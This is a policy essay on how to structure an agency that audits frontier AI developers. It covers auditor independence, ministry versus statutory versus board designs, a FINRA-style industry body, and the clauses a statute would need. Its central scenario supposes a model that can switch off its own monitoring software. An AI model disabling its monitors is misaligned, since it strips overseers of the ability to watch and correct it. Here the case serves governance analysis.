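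The Act's section on audits requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but puts nobody in charge of judging it. In September 2026, California enacted a law on the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the date as 9 September). A 2025 version of the bill would have had a state agency enrol auditors and set minimum standards for audits that state law requires, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). It would also have let the public report misconduct by auditors. The agency expected the programme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That would have paid for at least one moderate audit of each of five developers, although the register would also have covered auditors of other AI systems.

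California's frontier AI law does not require an outside audit. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, asks what standard the state's registered inspectors are supposed to apply, since nobody has written a detailed one for them.

#### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Private audits can work much better if the company doesn't choose the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were well above it. The researchers randomly selected half of the plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund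 and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

An AI audit agency could copy this arrangement. But a smoke measurement is easier to repeat than a three-month investigation of an AI developer, and Gujarat has many more plants and auditors than the world has frontier developers.

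The small number of developers also makes it hard for an audit firm to avoid depending on any one client. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15% of their income. A firm whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven to keep each below 15%. If there are only five frontier developers, a firm that audits nobody else cannot meet even the 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be higher. Firms with other business could meet it more easily, but they would be less specialised.

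Supervising auditors also requires people who understand the audits. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects accountancy firms and has a five-member board. Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB staff hired by the accountancy firm KPMG helped it obtain secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An agency that only inspects auditors can therefore have the same problems as one that does the audits, with staff leaking secrets to the firms they oversee or leaving to work for them.

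With only five developers to audit, a separate licensing system would save little effort, since the agency would need its own experts anyway. The agency would do better to run the most sensitive tests itself and hire private auditors for more ordinary work. It would choose these auditors and pay them from a central fund. If the industry grew to 50 developers, licensing would make much more sense.

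### One fault and four designs

Suppose that on 1 March an agency's auditors find that a new model can switch off the software that monitors it. The developer plans to release the model on 15 March and thinks the auditors are exaggerating. The minister has just announced that the developer will build a huge data centre, and wants the agency to hold back the finding until April. In all four designs, the law lets whoever holds the agency's powers delay the release for 30 days and publish a summary of the reason.

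| | Who decides | How the minister can stop it | Who learns of it before release | Who answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit | The minister | By doing nothing | The auditors, a few officials and the developer | The minister, if parliament finds out |
| Executive agency | The chief executive, in the minister's name | By an instruction | Also the advisory board and the permanent secretary | The minister, who may blame the chief executive |
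| Single-head statutory agency paid by levy | The head | By persuading or removing the head | Parliament and the public, if the head publishes | The head |
| Board-led body | The board, by majority | By persuading or replacing a majority | The board's members, then the public if they publish | The board, usually through its chair |

#### The ministry unit

The unit's director writes to the minister on 1 March. The minister doesn't reply, and the developer releases the model two weeks later. Nobody has given an improper order, so a member of parliament who asked for one would truthfully be told that none exists. A parliamentary committee could question the director, but it would first have to hear of the fault, and the director would have to answer on the minister's behalf.

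A minister who wanted to act could do so faster under this design than under any other. Backed by the whole government, the minister might delay the release within an hour by calling the developer's chief executive.

#### The executive agency

The chief executive can sign the order on 2 March, so the minister has to intervene to prevent it. Intervening leaves a record, which may discourage a cautious minister, but it would be lawful because the power belongs to the minister. Members of the advisory board could resign in protest, but they could not publish the finding.

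#### The single-head statutory agency

The head signs the order and sends a summary to parliament the same day. The minister has no legal power to cancel the order. The developer can ask a court to suspend it, and a judge can hear the evidence in private. If the law requires a stated reason for dismissing the head, the minister would struggle to find a convincing one within two weeks. Otherwise, the minister could dismiss the head that evening, and an acting head could withdraw the order the next morning.

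The developer helps to pay for the agency, but this gives it little power over the result if the treasury guarantees the budget.

The danger in this design is that the head gives in to pressure from the minister. The minister could hint at a future ambassadorship, and the head might then wait for more tests before acting against a developer. Nobody else in the agency could overrule that decision, and the head might even believe the tests were necessary. A head who stands firm and turns out to be wrong also takes all the blame for costing the developer a month's sales.

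#### The board-led body

The chair needs a few days to bring nine part-time members to a secure room, because they cannot discuss the fault by email. Two of them leave the meeting because they have worked for the developer, so a decision takes four of the remaining seven votes. If each member has a 30% chance of giving in to the minister, and they decide independently, the chance that at least four give in is about 13%, compared with 30% for a single head with the same character. But if the minister had chosen members who each had a 60% chance of giving in, the board would give in about 71% of the time, so its advantage depends on who appointed it.

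A board could also let its chief executive issue urgent orders, which the board would review afterwards. The chief executive would then act as quickly as a single head, and the minister would still have to win over a majority of the board to reverse an order.

On this test, the two designs within the ministry do badly whenever the minister is the problem. A single head can act fastest without the minister's consent, but a board is harder for the minister to persuade. A single-head agency therefore needs rules that make it difficult for the head to give in quietly, and most of the clauses its statute would need serve that purpose.

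### Would an industry-funded board be safer?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a very different body in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. The firms fund it, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, and its board has more public representatives than industry representatives.

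Under his plan, developers would submit models for tests of dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg report that a board of independent technical experts would review the models. They also report that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop a similar plan, under which a new regulator would report to the SEC. By September, Gadinis was describing the Treasury's proposed regulator as reporting to a Treasury official, so the plan may have changed.

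Such a body could pay its staff far more than a government can, and its technical experts could examine each other's reasoning. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the plan. Companies had found the government unpredictable that summer, after export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline temporarily, and a standing body with published tests would be easier to plan for.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues more bluntly against a government auditor. He says nobody should trust the findings of a new federal AI agency, because the president can dismiss its head after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He would rather have an independent board write safety standards and private auditors check compliance. His precedent is international accounting standards, which a part-time group set up by accountants' own organisations began writing in 1973.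 In 2001 the group's members became full-time, left their firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

This is a serious argument in the United States, where a law can no longer do much to protect the head of a powerful agency. It is weaker in Canada or Sweden, where governments still accept legal limits on what they can do to an agency. Even in the United States, the argument has several replies.

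Writing a standard is different from catching a company that breaks it. Before it collapsed in 2001, the energy company Enron had accounting standards to follow and a famous auditing firm, which it chose and paid. Congress then created the PCAOB because standards and private auditors had not been enough.

A private board would not remove the president's influence either. FINRA answers to the SEC, and after *Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a private body might be unable to block a model until a government official had reviewed the order. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper on whether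 the Constitution permits such a body. Still, a president who wanted to suppress a finding would have to work through the SEC and the board. That would involve more witnesses and take time, which could matter if a model were two weeks from release.

Industry funding is another weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares it to the funding of credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose debts they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. With five developers paying, each would have far more influence than any one of the thousands of brokerage firms has at FINRA. The article also warns that a board's public members may acquire conflicts of interest over time.

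FINRA's record is mixed. Allen Stanford, a Texan financier, sold about $7 billion of fraudulent investments before the authorities stopped him in 2009. A committee of FINRA's board later found that the organisation had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. But the SEC, a government commission, had suspected Stanford since 1997, according to its inspector general. Neither FINRA's private board nor the public commission ensured that warnings led to action. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

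Gadinis himself gives OpenAI's nonprofit board as an example of a board that failed. It was supposed to check the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he was back within five days and most of its members left. It had the legal power to dismiss him but could not withstand pressure from the company's staff and investors.

The proposals are most convincing on standards. A group can spend a year deciding how securely a developer should store its models, and will probably decide better than one person. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends separating this work from testing and funding it from outside the industry. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework also separates the two. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, a federal institute would write the standards, and independent auditors would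 check that developers met them before release. A country could therefore have a board set standards and a single head issue findings, which often cannot wait for a board to meet.

### What the statute would need

For a single-head agency, the law would have to do at least the following.

- Cover models in development and models that a company uses only internally. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill before Congress, would apply only to systems that companies offer to others, and would leave out incidents during structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. The Hugging Face incident might have fallen outside it on both counts.
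- Give the head, and not the minister, the power to enter premises, copy records, question staff in private and run tests that the developer cannot watch. The agency should set the security rules for this work, with a judge to settle disputes. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, auditors should be free to draw the worst conclusion and publish it.
- Give the head a single long term and protection against removal, and name a deputy who takes over automatically. Otherwise a minister could dismiss the head and install a friendly replacement for the crucial two weeks.
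- Forbid ministers to give instructions about individual findings. If a minister asks for a delay in publishing the details of a flaw, the developer should not be able to release the model in the meantime.
- Require the head to consult a small panel of outside experts within 48 hours of any finding that could stop a release. The head could overrule the panel, but only in writing, and parliament would receive both opinions. The panel would supply some of a board's pooled judgement, and its members would notice if the head suddenly went quiet.
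- Spread the appointment of that panel among several people, including the opposition. A proposal by Representative Pramila Jayapal would have state attorneys general from both parties advise a new federal AI authority (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). A president cannot dismiss them.
- Send every full report to a few members of parliament with security clearance, and a summary to the public by a fixed date.
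- Pay the agency a fixed sum for several years and recover it through a levy, with an audit committee that parliament appoints.
- Let the agency set its own pay, forbid auditors to own shares in developers, and move them to a different developer every few years.
- Let the agency choose, pay and recheck private auditors.
- Give developers a quick appeal in a private hearing, and keep the agency's order in force until the judge decides. A mistaken order could cost a developer a great deal, so the appeal should take days and not months.

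The law also has to settle what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government did not finish the review in time, MeriTalk reports. That would protect companies from slow officials, but it would also let a minister get a model released by keeping the agency short of staff. If developers had to wait for the review to finish, an understaffed agency could block a harmless model indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would let the agency's head extend the deadline once, for stated reasons, and then allow a release with a public warning that the audit is incomplete.

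### When another design would be better

A ministry unit suits a country with no frontier developers of its own, because a minister can bargain for access to foreign models, as Britain's did with Washington. It is also adequate if the body will only give advice, and it can start work within weeks. A government that begins this way should set a legal deadline for turning the unit into a statutory agency, since Britain promised to convert its Institute but has not yet done so.

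An executive agency might suit routine work, such as registering private auditors and collecting their reports. Ministers have little reason to interfere with that work, and an executive agency would save the cost of a wholly separate body.

A board becomes more attractive if the agency also has to decide how much risk society should accept. That is largely a question of values, on which a head chosen for technical skill has no special authority. A board would also make sense if there were too many developers for one person to read every file, or if a government could not find a head whom both the industry and its critics respected. But several different people or bodies would need to appoint its members. Under Uhrig's test, the government would also have to give the board full power over the agency, including the power to choose the chief executive.

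In the United States, neither a single head nor a board would have much protection from the president, so the number of separate bodies that can examine the same model may matter more than which of the two runs the agency. A president can dismiss the head of a federal agency but not the attorney general of Illinois or the director of Britain's AI Security Institute. Private auditors would be another group able to examine the model.

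Congress could remove part of this protection. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. An outline that one sponsor, Lori Trahan, published on 19 November would instead keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her new version would also require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, though President Trump could still veto it.
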